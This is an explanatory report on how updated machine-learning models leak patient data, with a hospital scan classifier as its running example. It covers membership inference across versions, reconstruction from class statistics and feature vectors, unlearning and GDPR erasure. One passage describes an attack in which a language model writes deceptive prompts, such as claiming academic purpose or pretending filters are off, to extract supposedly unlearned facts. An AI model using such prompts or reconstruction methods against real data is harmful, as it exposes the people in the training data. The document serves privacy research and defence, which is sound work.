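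A small replay buffer would dilute the new scans very little. If each step mixes 100 new scans with 50 stored ones, as in Desai and colleagues' experiment, the new scans still make up two thirds of the total. The hospital could instead combine four quarters of scans into one update. Larger updates leaked less with either method and usually improve the model more, but the hospital would have to keep some scans for up to a year.

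Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compared retraining a model from scratch with continuing to train the old one. They measured how much a phrase's probability rose between versions, relative to its old value. For "Little resistance was offered", which occurred 12 times in the newsgroup, the score was 22 after retraining and 215 after further training on the newsgroup messages alone. When they mixed in other new text equal to a tenth of the original data, the score was 25 after retraining and 2 after further training. Retraining therefore exposed the phrase about equally in both cases. Further training exposed it far more than retraining did when the private messages were the entire update, and less when they were a small part of it.

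### The cost to old patients

Training on all the data also means using every old patient's scan to train every release. In *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how leaks add up when several models train on the same records. The models did different tasks, such as estimating age and gender from the same faces. An attacker reached an AUC of 65.6% by combining the outputs of three models and 78.2% by combining six. On HAM10000, a set of skin images, combining models raised attack accuracy by 7.8% over the best attack on a single model.

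Successive versions of one classifier should add less, because they make similar mistakes. Huang and colleagues express the gain from *k* models as a factor α. If every model leaks equally and the correlation between any two models' leaks is ρ, their formula reduces to

α = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Four models give a factor of 4 if their leaks are unrelated, but only 1.08 if the leaks have a correlation of 0.9. The hospital's quarterly versions would probably be much closer to the lower figure, particularly if each is trained further from the previous one, but nobody seems to have measured this.

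Updating a model can also make old training records recoverable again. Fine-tuning experiments by Chen and colleagues suggested this, but many of the email addresses they recovered may have been guesses. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) describes a cleaner test that applied the same fine-tuned additions to matched versions of a model. Recovery rose by 21 points in the version that had been trained on the target data and did not rise in the one that hadn't.

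### When the new patients are unlike the old ones

Most of these tests drew new and old records from the same source. To test a change of source, Jagielski and colleagues trained a classifier to tell animals from vehicles on 5,000 pictures of cats and aeroplanes. They then updated it with 50 pictures, some or all of them birds and cars. The non-members came from the same mixture, so the attack could not succeed just by spotting birds.

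The attack with the ratio was right 55.9% of the time when the new kinds made up a fifth of the update, and 68.7% when they made up all of it. With the difference, the share of correct accusations among the most suspicious tenth rose from 73% to 98%. If only one tested record in ten were a member, the 98% would fall to about 84%. In a milder change, from cats to dogs and from cars to trucks, overall accuracy fell as the share of new kinds grew. The likely reason for the contrast is that a model has to fit individual new records closely when its earlier training is of little use for them.

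The attack also exposed some pictures more than others. When a fifth of the update came from the new kinds, the attack was right for 78% of those pictures and 42% of the familiar ones. The hospital's second quarter resembles the sharp change, since the HIV clinic's patients have a disease the classifier has never seen. If the hospital mixed a few of their scans with many from the general wards, theirs would probably be the easiest to detect, and these are the patients for whom membership reveals most. However, changing the source of the photographs while keeping the same classes produced no steady trend, so the result may not hold for every kind of shift.

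### Larger models with a public starting point

An attacker needs an earlier version of the model, but it doesn't have to come from the hospital. If the hospital's engineers started from a public pre-trained network, the attacker can use that. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta, on 8,000 medical exam questions. The best attack on the fine-tuned model alone had an AUC of 68.9%. Subtracting the same score computed with the public model raised the AUC to 77.5%. The gain varied between attacks. The AUC rose from 55.1% to 64.6% for an attack that compares a text with slightly reworded versions, but only from 60.0% to 60.9% for one that uses plain loss.

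The number of passes over the data mattered more. These figures come from three passes. After ten, the best attacks on Llama-2 approached 100% with or without the public model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes the greater exposure of fine-tuned models to small datasets and repeated passes. At each training step, Ran and colleagues randomly switched off most of the connections they were training, which reduced the leakage with little loss of performance.

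*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes an attack that scores slightly altered versions of a record on an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, to estimate how a model would treat the record without having memorised it. This consistently improved the attack's results, but outsiders can do it only if they have such a checkpoint.

Someone with both sets of weights can also learn what kind of data went into an update, even without a target record. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared an original and a fine-tuned language model and picked the public web documents that best explained the change. A news classifier trained on their selection was 80% accurate, against 65% with randomly chosen text and 88% for the expert benchmark. The method finds similar public text but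 does not recover the private records. The equivalent for a hospital would be a partner working out that an update came from an HIV clinic, but nobody seems to have tested this on scans.

None of this later work uses a large model to repeat the comparison between new data alone and all the data. The evidence for the crossover therefore comes only from small classifiers and from language models from 2019.

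### Auditing private updates

An audit of differentially private training attacks the resulting model to see how much of the leakage that the guarantee permits is real. If half the tested records are members, the guarantee caps the share of correct accusations, *p*, at e^ε / (1 + e^ε), apart from the allowance for rare failures. Turned around, this gives

ε ≥ ln(p / (1 − p))

An attack that is reliably right in 63% of its accusations therefore shows that ε is at least 0.53.

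Jagielski and colleagues audited private updates that added 100 clothing pictures to a model's training data. When they trained on the new pictures alone, with a stated ε between 0.12 and 1.09, the attack showed that the true ε was at least roughly a quarter to a half of the stated value. Earlier audits of single models had shown only a tenth to a fifth, so comparing versions brings an attacker closer to the theoretical limit. When they trained on all the data, the audit could not show that ε was above zero, but they warn that this is weak evidence of safety. The audit used only 400 guesses for each ε, and chance visibly affected the results. At a stated ε of 0.26, the best attack was right in 59% of its accusations, above the theoretical maximum of about 56%.

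Other audits suggest caution about the exact figures. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) rechecked an audit that had used the same scores to choose its threshold and calculate its result. With a valid method, the demonstrated ε was 74% smaller at a stated ε of 1 and 12% smaller at a stated ε of 10. Jagielski and colleagues reported the best of several attacks, which can similarly inflate a result. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) found that attacks were much weaker when auditors could not see the intermediate updates, which favours releasing fewer versions.

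Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested skipping a release by training a model on private phrases and then on more public text before letting the attacker see it. The score of one planted phrase fell from 3.27 to 0.26, on a scale with a maximum of 5. The hospital could hold back the June version and release only the September one, though fine-tuning might recover some of the lost traces.

Private training also prevented the phrases from leaking, but on a small collection of text it reduced the share of next words that the model predicted correctly from about 23% to 11.9% at an ε of 5. The guarantee covered only single passages, not the whole update. To hide everything about a batch of 300 scans, including the fact that they came from an HIV clinic, the hospital would have to limit the influence of all 300 together. By the basic rule, keeping the total ε at 1 would leave each scan an ε of 1/300.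 The June classifier would then have to behave almost exactly like the March one, and it could not learn to recognise *Pneumocystis* pneumonia.

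## What class averages, feature statistics and classifier layers reveal

A hospital that has deleted its scans may still keep class averages, covariance matrices or a Gram matrix. An intruder in the data store would find these statistics instead of images, and researchers disagree about how much they reveal.

Yang, Cao and Chen (2026), in *WiMoT*, give the main reasons for thinking that class statistics reveal little. Their method recognises people's activities from the way their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. It learns one room, day or user after another, keeps a count, an average and a covariance matrix for each activity, and deletes the recordings. They argue that nobody can recover a single recording from the stored numbers, because every set of recordings with the same average and covariance produces the same numbers. The numbers also describe feature vectors, so an attacker would have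 to reverse the feature extractor as well. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had made a stronger claim in *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout*, writing that attacks on features indicate that using prototypes "will not violate data privacy".

Yang and colleagues are more careful, conceding that statistics of small groups can still reveal information and that a formal guarantee would need added noise. They report no attack in their discussion of privacy. On three datasets, adding a small replay buffer changed their method's accuracy by less than 0.7 points, so if the statistics were safe, a hospital could give up its buffer with little change in accuracy.

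### When a summary is a record

If a diagnosis has one patient, its average is that patient's feature vector. With two patients, the average and the covariance matrix together give away both vectors. Suppose the two vectors are (8, 4) and (6, 8). The average is (7, 6), and the covariance matrix has the entries 2, −4, −4 and 8. For two records, this matrix is half the product of their difference with itself:

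Σ = ½ · d dᵀ

The attacker doubles the diagonal entries, 2 and 8, and takes square roots to find that the vectors differ by 2 in one feature and 4 in the other. These differences have opposite signs because the off-diagonal entry, −4, is negative. Adding half the difference to the average and subtracting it from the average gives the two vectors, (8, 4) and (6, 8).

A Gram matrix adds up products over all diagnoses, so a rare diagnosis doesn't expose anyone by itself. The danger comes when an intruder can compare two copies, such as the current file and last month's backup. If only one scan was added in between, the copies differ by exactly f fᵀ, where *f* is the scan's feature vector. A scan with the vector (5, 4) adds 25, 20, 20 and 16 to the matrix's entries. The square root of 25 is 5, and 20 divided by 5 is 4, so the vector is either (5, 4) or (−5, −4). An intruder who also has both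 copies of the class sums can tell which, because the sum for the patient's diagnosis has grown by (5, 4). That difference is the vector itself, so the class sums are enough without the Gram matrix.

Updating once a quarter instead of after every patient removes this extreme case. But subtracting one quarterly copy from the next still gives the Gram matrix of the new scans alone, just as subtracting successive averages isolates the new data. If a clinic adds 300 scans to 5,000 old ones, a new patient's scans are masked only by the others in that batch of 300, not by the 5,000 old ones.

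### How a larger group hides its members

Suppose the Gram matrix covers two scans with the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3). Its entries are 10, 6, 6 and 10. The vectors (2.83, 2.83) and (1.41, −1.41) give the same matrix, although neither belongs to a patient. Each is a mixture of the two real vectors. This holds in general. If *F* is a table with one row per scan, and *Q* is any matrix that rotates the list of scans, then

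(QF)ᵀ(QF) = Fᵀ(QᵀQ)F = FᵀF

Every row of QF mixes the vectors of all the patients, and an attacker who has only the Gram matrix cannot tell whether a row is one patient's vector or a mixture.

An attacker can use other information to narrow the choice. If both patients have the same diagnosis, their class sum is (4, 4), which rules out the second pair. Many networks also produce only non-negative features, and an attacker who knows this can reject any solution that contains −1.41.

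The average and covariance of *k* records leave (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom in the records' values, as long as *k* is no more than one above the number of features. The table gives this number for vectors of 512 features, the length that Yang and colleagues use.

| Records in the class | Numbers in all their feature vectors | Numbers that the average and covariance fix | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
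| 2 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 100% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 5,084 | 99% |
| 42 | 21,504 | 20,684 | 96% |
| 300 | 153,600 | 109,049 | 71% |
| 800 | 409,600 | 131,840 | 32% |
| 5,000 | 2,560,000 | 131,840 | 5% |

Each of their averages covers at least 42 recordings. At that size, the remaining 4% of freedom protects against simply reading a record back, because the unknown mixing affects every record in the class. The many-to-one argument is therefore correct for reconstruction, at least against an attacker who knows nothing else about the data.

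This protection is much weaker against membership inference. The covariance matrix of 42 records has variation in at most 41 of the 512 possible directions. Yang and colleagues mention this as a reason for lower accuracy, but it also weakens privacy. If an attacker subtracts the class average from a member's feature vector, the result lies entirely within those 41 directions, while a non-member's almost certainly would not. Someone with a person's recording, the extractor and the stored matrix can therefore check membership with a little algebra and no shadow models. The check no longer works for a class of 800 records, which vary in all 512 directions.

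Classifiers that lengthen their feature vectors would remain vulnerable to this check for longer. RanPAC expands each vector to 10,000 numbers, so a Gram matrix built from the first quarter's 5,000 scans covers at most half of the directions. An intruder who had the scan of the man with the old rib fractures could check whether it was one of the 5,000. Rounding errors in a real file might make the result unclear, particularly since the 10,000 numbers are all computed from 768.

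Compression may protect the training data with little loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues also tried storing only the 32 strongest directions of each covariance matrix and a single number for the rest. This shrank the store on one dataset from 108 MB to 7 MB, and accuracy fell by at most half a point. Compression would also prevent the exact check for a class of 42, though an approximate version might still work.

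### Membership attacks on class averages

The best published test of such statistics comes from federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their records. In *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes* (Salami, Buzzega and colleagues, 2024), each organisation sends a central server the average and variance of every feature for each class. In the test, an attacker has one organisation's statistics for a class and feature vectors of that class from all the organisations, and must identify which vectors were used to compute the statistics.

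The attack worked much better when each average covered fewer images. With about 15 images per average, the best attack reached an AUC of 84.6% and found 30.1% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With about 160 images, the AUC was 55.8% and the attack found 3.4% of members. On CIFAR-100, it found 2.5%.

Salami and colleagues call the defence practically effective even for the small groups, because the attacker still missed at least 70% of members. That seems too generous, because if one candidate in ten were a member, 77% of the people the attacker identified as members would actually be members. The missed members would do little to reassure a patient whose membership in a group reveals that they attended an HIV clinic.

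The near-chance scores for larger groups are also weaker evidence than they look. The attack measures how well a candidate fits the stored average but ignores how typical the candidate is of the class in general. LiRA does better than a plain loss threshold because it accounts for this. In an idealised case with 768 independent, normally distributed features, an attacker who knows the general population's average could reach an AUC of about 94% against an average of 160 vectors. Real features are far from independent, so the true figure must be lower, but a better attack could well beat 55.8%.

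Theory supports treating membership inference and reconstruction as separate threats. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) notes that, under one assumed data distribution, resisting membership inference requires a dataset whose size grows polynomially with the number of features, whereas preventing reconstruction can be much easier. This gap may not always exist. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that, for one specially constructed distribution, any sufficiently accurate membership test can be used to build a reconstruction attack.

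Salami and colleagues concede that their statistics can reveal facts about a whole site, such as its patients' demographics. This can matter even if no patient is identifiable. If the average for "no finding" shifted sharply when the HIV clinic's scans arrived, an observer could learn something about everyone in that quarter's batch.

### Many recordings of one person

An average over many records may still describe only one person. On one of their datasets, Yang and colleagues treat each of nine users as a separate stage of training and keep separate statistics for each user and gesture. Each average covers about 75 recordings, all from the same person. By the many-to-one argument, averaging protects any single recording, but it doesn't hide how that person moves, which the average describes better than any one recording could.

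Their classifier uses this. To label a new recording, it first estimates how likely the recording is to come from each earlier stage, and in this dataset each stage corresponds to a person. An intruder could use the same calculation to guess who was in the room.

*Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (2025) describes tests that fit this risk better. One checks whether any of a person's recordings were in the training data. Others train a classifier to identify the person or their location from released feature vectors, using a dataset that Yang and colleagues also used. A hospital would need a similar test for patients with chronic illnesses. If one patient supplied 30 of the 42 scans behind an average, the total of 42 would be a poor measure of that patient's protection.

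### Turning a feature vector back into an image

The other argument for summaries is that an attacker would still have to reverse the extractor. A network that turns a scan into 768 numbers discards most of the information in the scan, so it can't be reversed exactly. The attacker instead looks for an image that would produce the same vector, and there are two common ways to find one.

One is a search that, like DeepInversion's, adjusts an image of random noise step by step, but here the goal is to match the image's feature vector to the target. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) adjust the weights of a second network that generates the image, rather than the image itself, because such networks tend to produce natural-looking pictures. Each vector takes about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

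The other way is to train a decoder. The attacker collects images of the same kind, computes their feature vectors, and trains a generative model to generate each image from its vector. Once trained, the decoder can process stolen vectors quickly. A partner hospital would be well placed to reconstruct the hospital's scans this way, since it has its own chest scans and a copy of the extractor.

Salami and colleagues used only searches. In one test, they gave the attacker the feature vector of a real training image, and the search recovered at most a hint of the class. In another, they drew a random vector from a class's stored distribution, and the search produced shapeless noise. They show one image for each test. If a search cannot recover an image from its own feature vector, its failure on an average is no evidence that averaging protects anyone. Oz and colleagues got recognisable images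 from a similar network with a similar search, so the feature vector probably held more information than the first test recovered.

### Raw vectors and samples from a distribution

Beitollahi, Bie and colleagues ran a stronger test with a trained decoder in *Parametric Feature Transfer* (2024). In their method, FedPFT, each organisation models the feature vectors of each class as a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell-shaped clouds, and sends the server only the mixture's parameters. The server draws artificial vectors from the mixture for prototype rehearsal.

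Their attacker trained a decoder on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the victim had 10,000 others. They removed the 1,000 private images most similar to the attacker's, because the decoder could have reproduced near-duplicates it had seen in training. They scored reconstructions with SSIM, a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical images. For two extractors, the table gives the average SSIM over the 90 private images with the closest matches. As a baseline, they looked for the closest matches among the attacker's own images, without reconstruction.

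| What the decoder received | ResNet-50 | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Raw feature vectors | 0.535 | 0.674 |
| Vectors drawn from the clouds | 0.508 | 0.497 |
| Vectors drawn from clouds with added noise (ε = 10) | 0.483 | 0.452 |
| Nothing (the attacker's own images) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Raw vectors from the masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, clearly revealed the private images. The attacker could also identify good reconstructions without the originals. Drawing ten per vector and keeping those that agreed best with one another still gave an average similarity of 0.579. With ResNet-50, the advantage over the baseline was small by this measure but larger by one designed to match human judgement. A hospital that stores individual feature vectors instead of scans therefore gains less protection than it might expect.

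Vectors drawn from the clouds did about as well as the attacker's own images, so the attack recovered nothing useful. But the test has limits. A randomly drawn vector doesn't come from a real person's image, so it is unsurprising that the attack couldn't turn one into somebody's photograph. An intruder would have the clouds' parameters and could examine each centre directly. Each class also held about 1,000 images, so the test didn't cover small groups.

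With this method, each cloud is likely to summarise only a small group of images, because the method works best with many clouds. On CIFAR-100, divided among 50 organisations, the most accurate version used up to 100 clouds per class and took up 1.2 GB, about 12 times as much as the 97 MB of raw feature vectors. With a summary that large, many clouds may rest on a single image, and the centre of such a cloud is that image's feature vector.

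Beitollahi and colleagues also offer a differentially private version, but they set δ, the allowance for failures, to one divided by the number of images the organisation has in the class. This is too lax, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy it. For a class with a single image, δ is 1 and there is no guarantee. A stricter δ requires a lot of noise for small groups. By their formula, protecting the average and covariance of 42 vectors of length 1 with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ needs noise with a standard deviation of 0.76 on each number, while a typical number in such a vector with 512 features is about 0.04.

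### Newer decoders and the choice of extractor

Decoders have improved since then. *TrustCLIP* (Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) attacked CLIP, a widely used network trained on images and their captions. The attack used IP-Adapter, a public add-on that lets a image generator generate images from CLIP features. The reconstructions preserved layout and pose, and revealed people's apparent age and gender, skin tone, facial expression and surroundings.

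The attack used the full sequence of vectors that CLIP produces for an image. A classifier that keeps one vector per scan gives an attacker less information, and an average over many scans gives even less. A good generator can also invent plausible details, so a sharp reconstruction may not be accurate.

The extractor affects how easily features can be reversed, but the effect depends on the attack. Athanasiou and colleagues say that CLIP features are easier to reverse than those of networks trained on images alone. Oz and colleagues found that their search failed on CLIP, so they had to use a ready-made decoder, which produced images of the right kind that resembled the originals less. Among the networks where the search worked, DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, was harder to reverse than its predecessor DINO. A hospital shouldn't choose an extractor for privacy based on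 results from only one kind of attack.

A filter between the extractor and the classifier may help more. Athanasiou and colleagues trained a small filter to make the decoder's reconstructions worse while keeping the classifier accurate. Accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the original, and the reconstructions were 2.5 times further from the real images by one measure of perceived similarity, even though each attacker's decoder was retrained on the features it attacked. This works because recognising an object takes less detail than reconstructing its image. That may be less true of medical scans, where a diagnosis can depend on fine detail, and the filter is not guaranteed to stop a better decoder.

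### Recovering feature vectors from a classifier's last layers

Even a hospital that keeps no statistics may release a classifier trained on feature vectors. Oz and colleagues tested whether the vectors can be recovered from such a classifier. They froze a large public network and trained small classifiers on its output, each with 768 inputs, a hidden layer of 500 units and one output. Each training set had 100 photographs, either of food or of plants and animals, with 50 in each of two classes. Nearly all the classifiers were more than 95% accurate on new images.

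The attack extends the one by Haim and colleagues, but solves for feature vectors instead of images:

1. It runs the search up to 100 times with different settings, which yields 25,000 to 50,000 candidate vectors.
2. It groups similar candidates together, because good ones tend to cluster.
3. It averages the candidates in each of the 45 largest groups.
4. It turns those averages into images with the search described earlier.

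The attack uses this grouping instead of the comparison with real training images that Haim and colleagues relied on, and it still produced images that visibly resembled training photographs. The best reconstructions came from the images closest to the boundary between the classes, as the theory predicts.

The attack worked without excessive training. In one test, vectors became recoverable after about 1,000 passes over the data, and their number levelled off after about 2,000 passes, while accuracy on new images was still rising. Oz and colleagues counted a training vector as recovered if its cosine similarity to a candidate was above 0.75 (vectors in the same direction have a similarity of 1). They recovered vectors from training sets of up to 2,000 images, and they recovered a larger share when the classifier had more weights per image.

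The hospital can estimate its own risk by comparing the number of weights with the number of unknowns, as for the original attack. A classifier of this size for three diagnoses has about 385,000 weights. Each scan adds 769 unknowns, 768 for its features and one for its influence on the weights. A clinic with 300 scans has about 231,000 unknowns, so the weights could in principle determine all the feature vectors. A clinic with 5,000 scans has 3.8 million unknowns, ten times the number of weights.

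To defend against the attack, Oz and colleagues suggest using fewer weights, more training images, or training without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The attack works much worse without that penalty, though removing it may also reduce accuracy on new images. The attack also works poorly on classifiers with a single linear layer, probably because they have so few weights. A layer that maps 768 features to three diagnoses has 2,304 weights, roughly as many as the unknown feature values of three scans.

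A linear layer can still expose a class with one patient. In a classifier made of running sums, the weights for such a class are

w = (G + λI)⁻¹ f

where *f* is the patient's feature vector. Anyone who knows *G* and λ can multiply them back and obtain *f*. A partner hospital that has received only the classifier doesn't know *G*, but could estimate it from its own chest scans, since *G* mostly reflects patterns that all scans share. How close the result would come to the patient's real vector is an open question. For a classifier that picks the nearest average, the partner needs no estimate, because the file already contains the vector.

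## Deletion requests and what the law counts as keeping data

Suppose that after the fourth quarterly update, the man with the old rib fractures asks the hospital to erase his data. His scan entered training in the second quarter, so it has influenced three releases of the classifier, and partner hospitals have copies of all three. The hospital can delete the scan file in seconds, but unlearning it is harder, because the hospital has to change the classifier to behave as if it had never trained on the scan. How well it can do that depends on what it kept.

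### What the hospital can undo

A hospital that kept every scan can delete a patient's scan and train a new classifier on the rest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, call this the most legitimate method, but one that takes a lot of computation for large datasets. The hospital can reduce the computation by going back to its March weights, which were trained without that scan, and repeating the three later updates without it. This requires the other patients' scans from all three quarters.

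SISA, a method from 2021, prepares for such requests by dividing the data into separate parts, called shards, and training a sub-model on each. It then averages the sub-models' answers. With 20,000 scans in five shards, the man's scan influences only one sub-model. If the hospital trains each sub-model quarter by quarter and saves a copy after every stage, it has to redo three of the four stages for that sub-model. That is about 15% of the original training if every stage takes the same amount of computation. However, each sub-model learns from only a fifth of the scans. If 12 patients had *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, each sub-model would be trained on scans from only two or three of them.

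A hospital that kept only class averages can subtract the man's share. If f is his feature vector and N the number of scans in his class, the new average is

μ_new = (N·μ − f) / (N − 1)

Running sums work the same way. The hospital subtracts f fᵀ from the Gram matrix and f from the sum for his class. In the earlier example with one feature, four scans with values 1, 3, 2 and 1 gave G = 15, c = 3 and a weight of 0.2. Removing the scan with value 2, which was not a pneumonia case, lowers G to 11 and leaves c at 3, so the weight becomes 3/11, or about 0.27. Fitting the other three scans from scratch gives the same weight.

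The subtraction requires f, which the hospital no longer has if it deleted the scan. It could fetch the scan from its medical archive, or the man could bring a copy, but it must recompute f with the same extractor that produced the original vector. If the hospital has trained the extractor further and shifted the old averages by estimate, the subtraction is only approximate. Storing every patient's feature vector would solve the problem, but the hospital would again be keeping individual records. The subtraction also exposes the man, as adding a single scan does, to an intruder who can compare copies of the class sums from before and after.

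If the hospital kept only the weights, it has no separate record of the man's contribution to subtract. Each training step started from weights that earlier steps had produced, so his influence is mixed with everyone else's. The hospital could avoid this by training a separate network for every task and deleting one on request. Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, describe such a method, CLPU, and note that its storage grows with every task. It would also delete too much here, because removing one man's data would mean losing everything the model learned from the second quarter, including how to recognise *Pneumocystis* pneumonia.

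### Retraining can expose the person who left

Even if a classifier is retrained perfectly after a patient's record is deleted, the old and new versions differ because of that patient. To test whether an attacker could use this difference, Chen and colleagues trained models on 5,000 records, deleted one record and retrained from scratch. Their attacker queried both versions with a record and judged whether it was the deleted one. The table compares this attack's AUC, in per cent, with that of an ordinary membership attack on the original model.

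| Model and data | Original model only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Instagram check-ins | 49.0 | 98.3 |
| Decision tree, census records | 49.7 | 88.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 63.0 | 88.1 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 54.8 | 71.9 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 49.6 | 51.1 |

In the first two rows, the original model had revealed nothing, so the deletion request itself created the privacy risk. The two CIFAR-10 networks are a poor guide to the risk at a well-run hospital, because they fitted their training images far better than new ones. The digits result shows that a network that generalises well can reveal almost nothing.

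Deleting several people's records at once makes each person slightly harder to identify. With logistic regression, removing ten records together lowered the attack's AUC from about 97% to 84%. Attacks on SISA were also weaker, because averaging over sub-models dilutes each record's influence. Chen and colleagues also found that returning only the top label made their attack almost no better than guessing.

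That last defence has not held up. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested newer attacks on data that included chest X-rays. These attacks use altered versions of an image and need only the top label. Although the classifier had been fully retrained, the best new attack identified deleted X-rays with 81% accuracy, while an ordinary attack on the original classifier was right 50% of the time. An attacker with both sets of weights could also reconstruct deleted X-rays, with an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.95, against 0.50 for a baseline without the second model. Chest X-rays look alike, so a high similarity is weaker evidence of a close match than it would be for family photographs, but the gain over the baseline is large.

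Deletion can also weaken privacy for patients whose records remain. When Qian and colleagues removed a random 10% of the training images and retrained, many of the remaining images became easier to identify as members. One likely reason is that a record stands out more when similar ones are removed. If half of the 12 *Pneumocystis* patients asked for erasure, the other six would make up the whole class. The effect is much smaller after a single deletion, where Chen and colleagues measured an AUC below 60% for the remaining records.

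### Unlearning without retraining

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead of training again. The strict standard compares the result with a retrained model. For every set B of possible models, an unlearning procedure must satisfy

Pr[unlearned model ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ B] + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. Full retraining achieves ε = δ = 0. The inequality is the one that defines differential privacy, so a hospital that trained privately with ε = 1 already meets it at ε = 1 when one patient asks, without changing anything. If ten patients ask, the guarantee weakens to ε = 10, and the hospital would have to retrain.

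Most approximate methods come with no such proof, so researchers test them by attacking them. UnCLe, by Adhikari and colleagues, is one of the few designed for continual learning. A second network generates the classifier's weights for each task from a short code. To unlearn a task, UnCLe trains this network to turn the task's code into random noise, while a penalty keeps its output for the other codes unchanged. This requires no old records. On CIFAR-100, each request took about 42 seconds. Accuracy fell to 10% on the unlearned tasks, which is chance for ten classes, and averaged 62.7% on the rest.

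Older unlearning methods did badly in the same tests. Removing one task hurt performance on others, and accuracy on the removed task rose again as the model learned new tasks, even though that task's records were no longer in the replay buffer. This recovery is not necessarily a privacy problem, since a model can get better at an old class without retaining any particular photograph.

The membership attack that Adhikari and colleagues ran on UnCLe was too weak to support their conclusion that the method protects privacy. The attack scored 50%, no better than guessing, but it scored between about 45% and 53% against every method, including one that was still 44% accurate on the CIFAR-100 tasks it had supposedly forgotten. In a side experiment on handwritten digits, it scored 49% against a variant of UnCLe that was still 95% accurate on the unlearned tasks. A convincing test would run a stronger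 attack, such as LiRA, before and after unlearning. UnCLe also removes only whole tasks, so it has the same drawback as CLPU when a single patient requests deletion.

### Facts that come back

The largest body of evidence on approximate unlearning comes from language models. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on invented biographies of 200 authors. They then used four unlearning methods to make the model forget two of the authors, whose biographies supplied 40 questions. Three of the methods looked nearly perfect on the standard measure, scoring at least 0.92 out of 1. A second language model then wrote prompts to get the facts back, for example by claiming an academic purpose or pretending that the filters were off, and rewrote the prompts that failed.

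The attacks succeeded in 72.8% to 84.3% of tests, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% on a model that had unlearned nothing. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes this as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that is hard to recover.

The gap is real, but the percentages overstate it. An automatic judge counted an answer as a leak if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person checked ten of the answers and found that the judge was wrong about three. One answer, which the judge scored as a strong leak, gave an author an architect father and a journalist mother, when the parents were a florist and a game developer. Some correct answers were easy to guess, such as Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Gupta and colleagues compared their attack rates with a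 model trained on every author rather than one trained without these two, so the share due to guessing is unknown. But other answers reproduced whole sentences from the biographies, which guessing cannot explain.

Several other studies point the same way:

- One unlearned model gave nonsense when asked for people's postcodes and earned a perfect score for forgetting. Reading the probabilities it assigned to possible next tokens recovered 97% of the postcodes, according to *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026).
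- *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered more than direct ones.
- In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before a short round of further training gave the most back after it. One model regained 28 points of accuracy from a starting point near chance.

Further training matters most for continual learning, where it happens by design. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, reversed unlearning by training on a small amount of loosely related text. Public medical articles were enough to bring back harmful material that a model had unlearned. A hospital that unlearned the man's scan in January could partly undo the unlearning with its ordinary March update, even if no one attacked the classifier. Qian and colleagues found that compressing an unlearned model to save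 memory can also restore some of what it had unlearned.

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some of these tests add substantial new information to the model, and so may teach it the answers instead of recovering them. This objection applies to tests that train the model on related material, but not to the postcodes, which came from the unlearned model's own probabilities, or to Gupta and colleagues' prompts, which didn't change the weights. Nobody has run a comparable set of tests on an image classifier that unlearned a single scan.

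### Erasure under European law

If the hospital is in the European Union, two rules of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply to the man's scan. Article 5 lets an organisation keep data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for its purpose, with longer periods allowed for scientific research under safeguards. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased on certain grounds, such as when they withdraw their consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data.

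The right has exceptions, which may cover one of the hospital's two copies of the scan but not the other. The hospital can keep the copy in its medical archive if the law requires it to store patient records, but no such duty covers the copy in the training store. An exception for research applies only where erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and losing one scan in 20,000 would hardly do that. An exception for legal claims covers disputes like the one that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats.

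Deadlines limit how far the hospital can hide a deletion among others. It has a month from the man's request to tell him what it has done, although Article 12 allows two more months for complex or numerous requests. At most, it could include his deletion in the next quarterly update, where thousands of new scans would mask the change. Doing this routinely would be hard to defend, since the extension is for difficult cases. Article 19 also requires the hospital to notify partners of the deletion if they received his data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Whether this duty covers partners that received only the classifier depends on whether the classifier contains his data.

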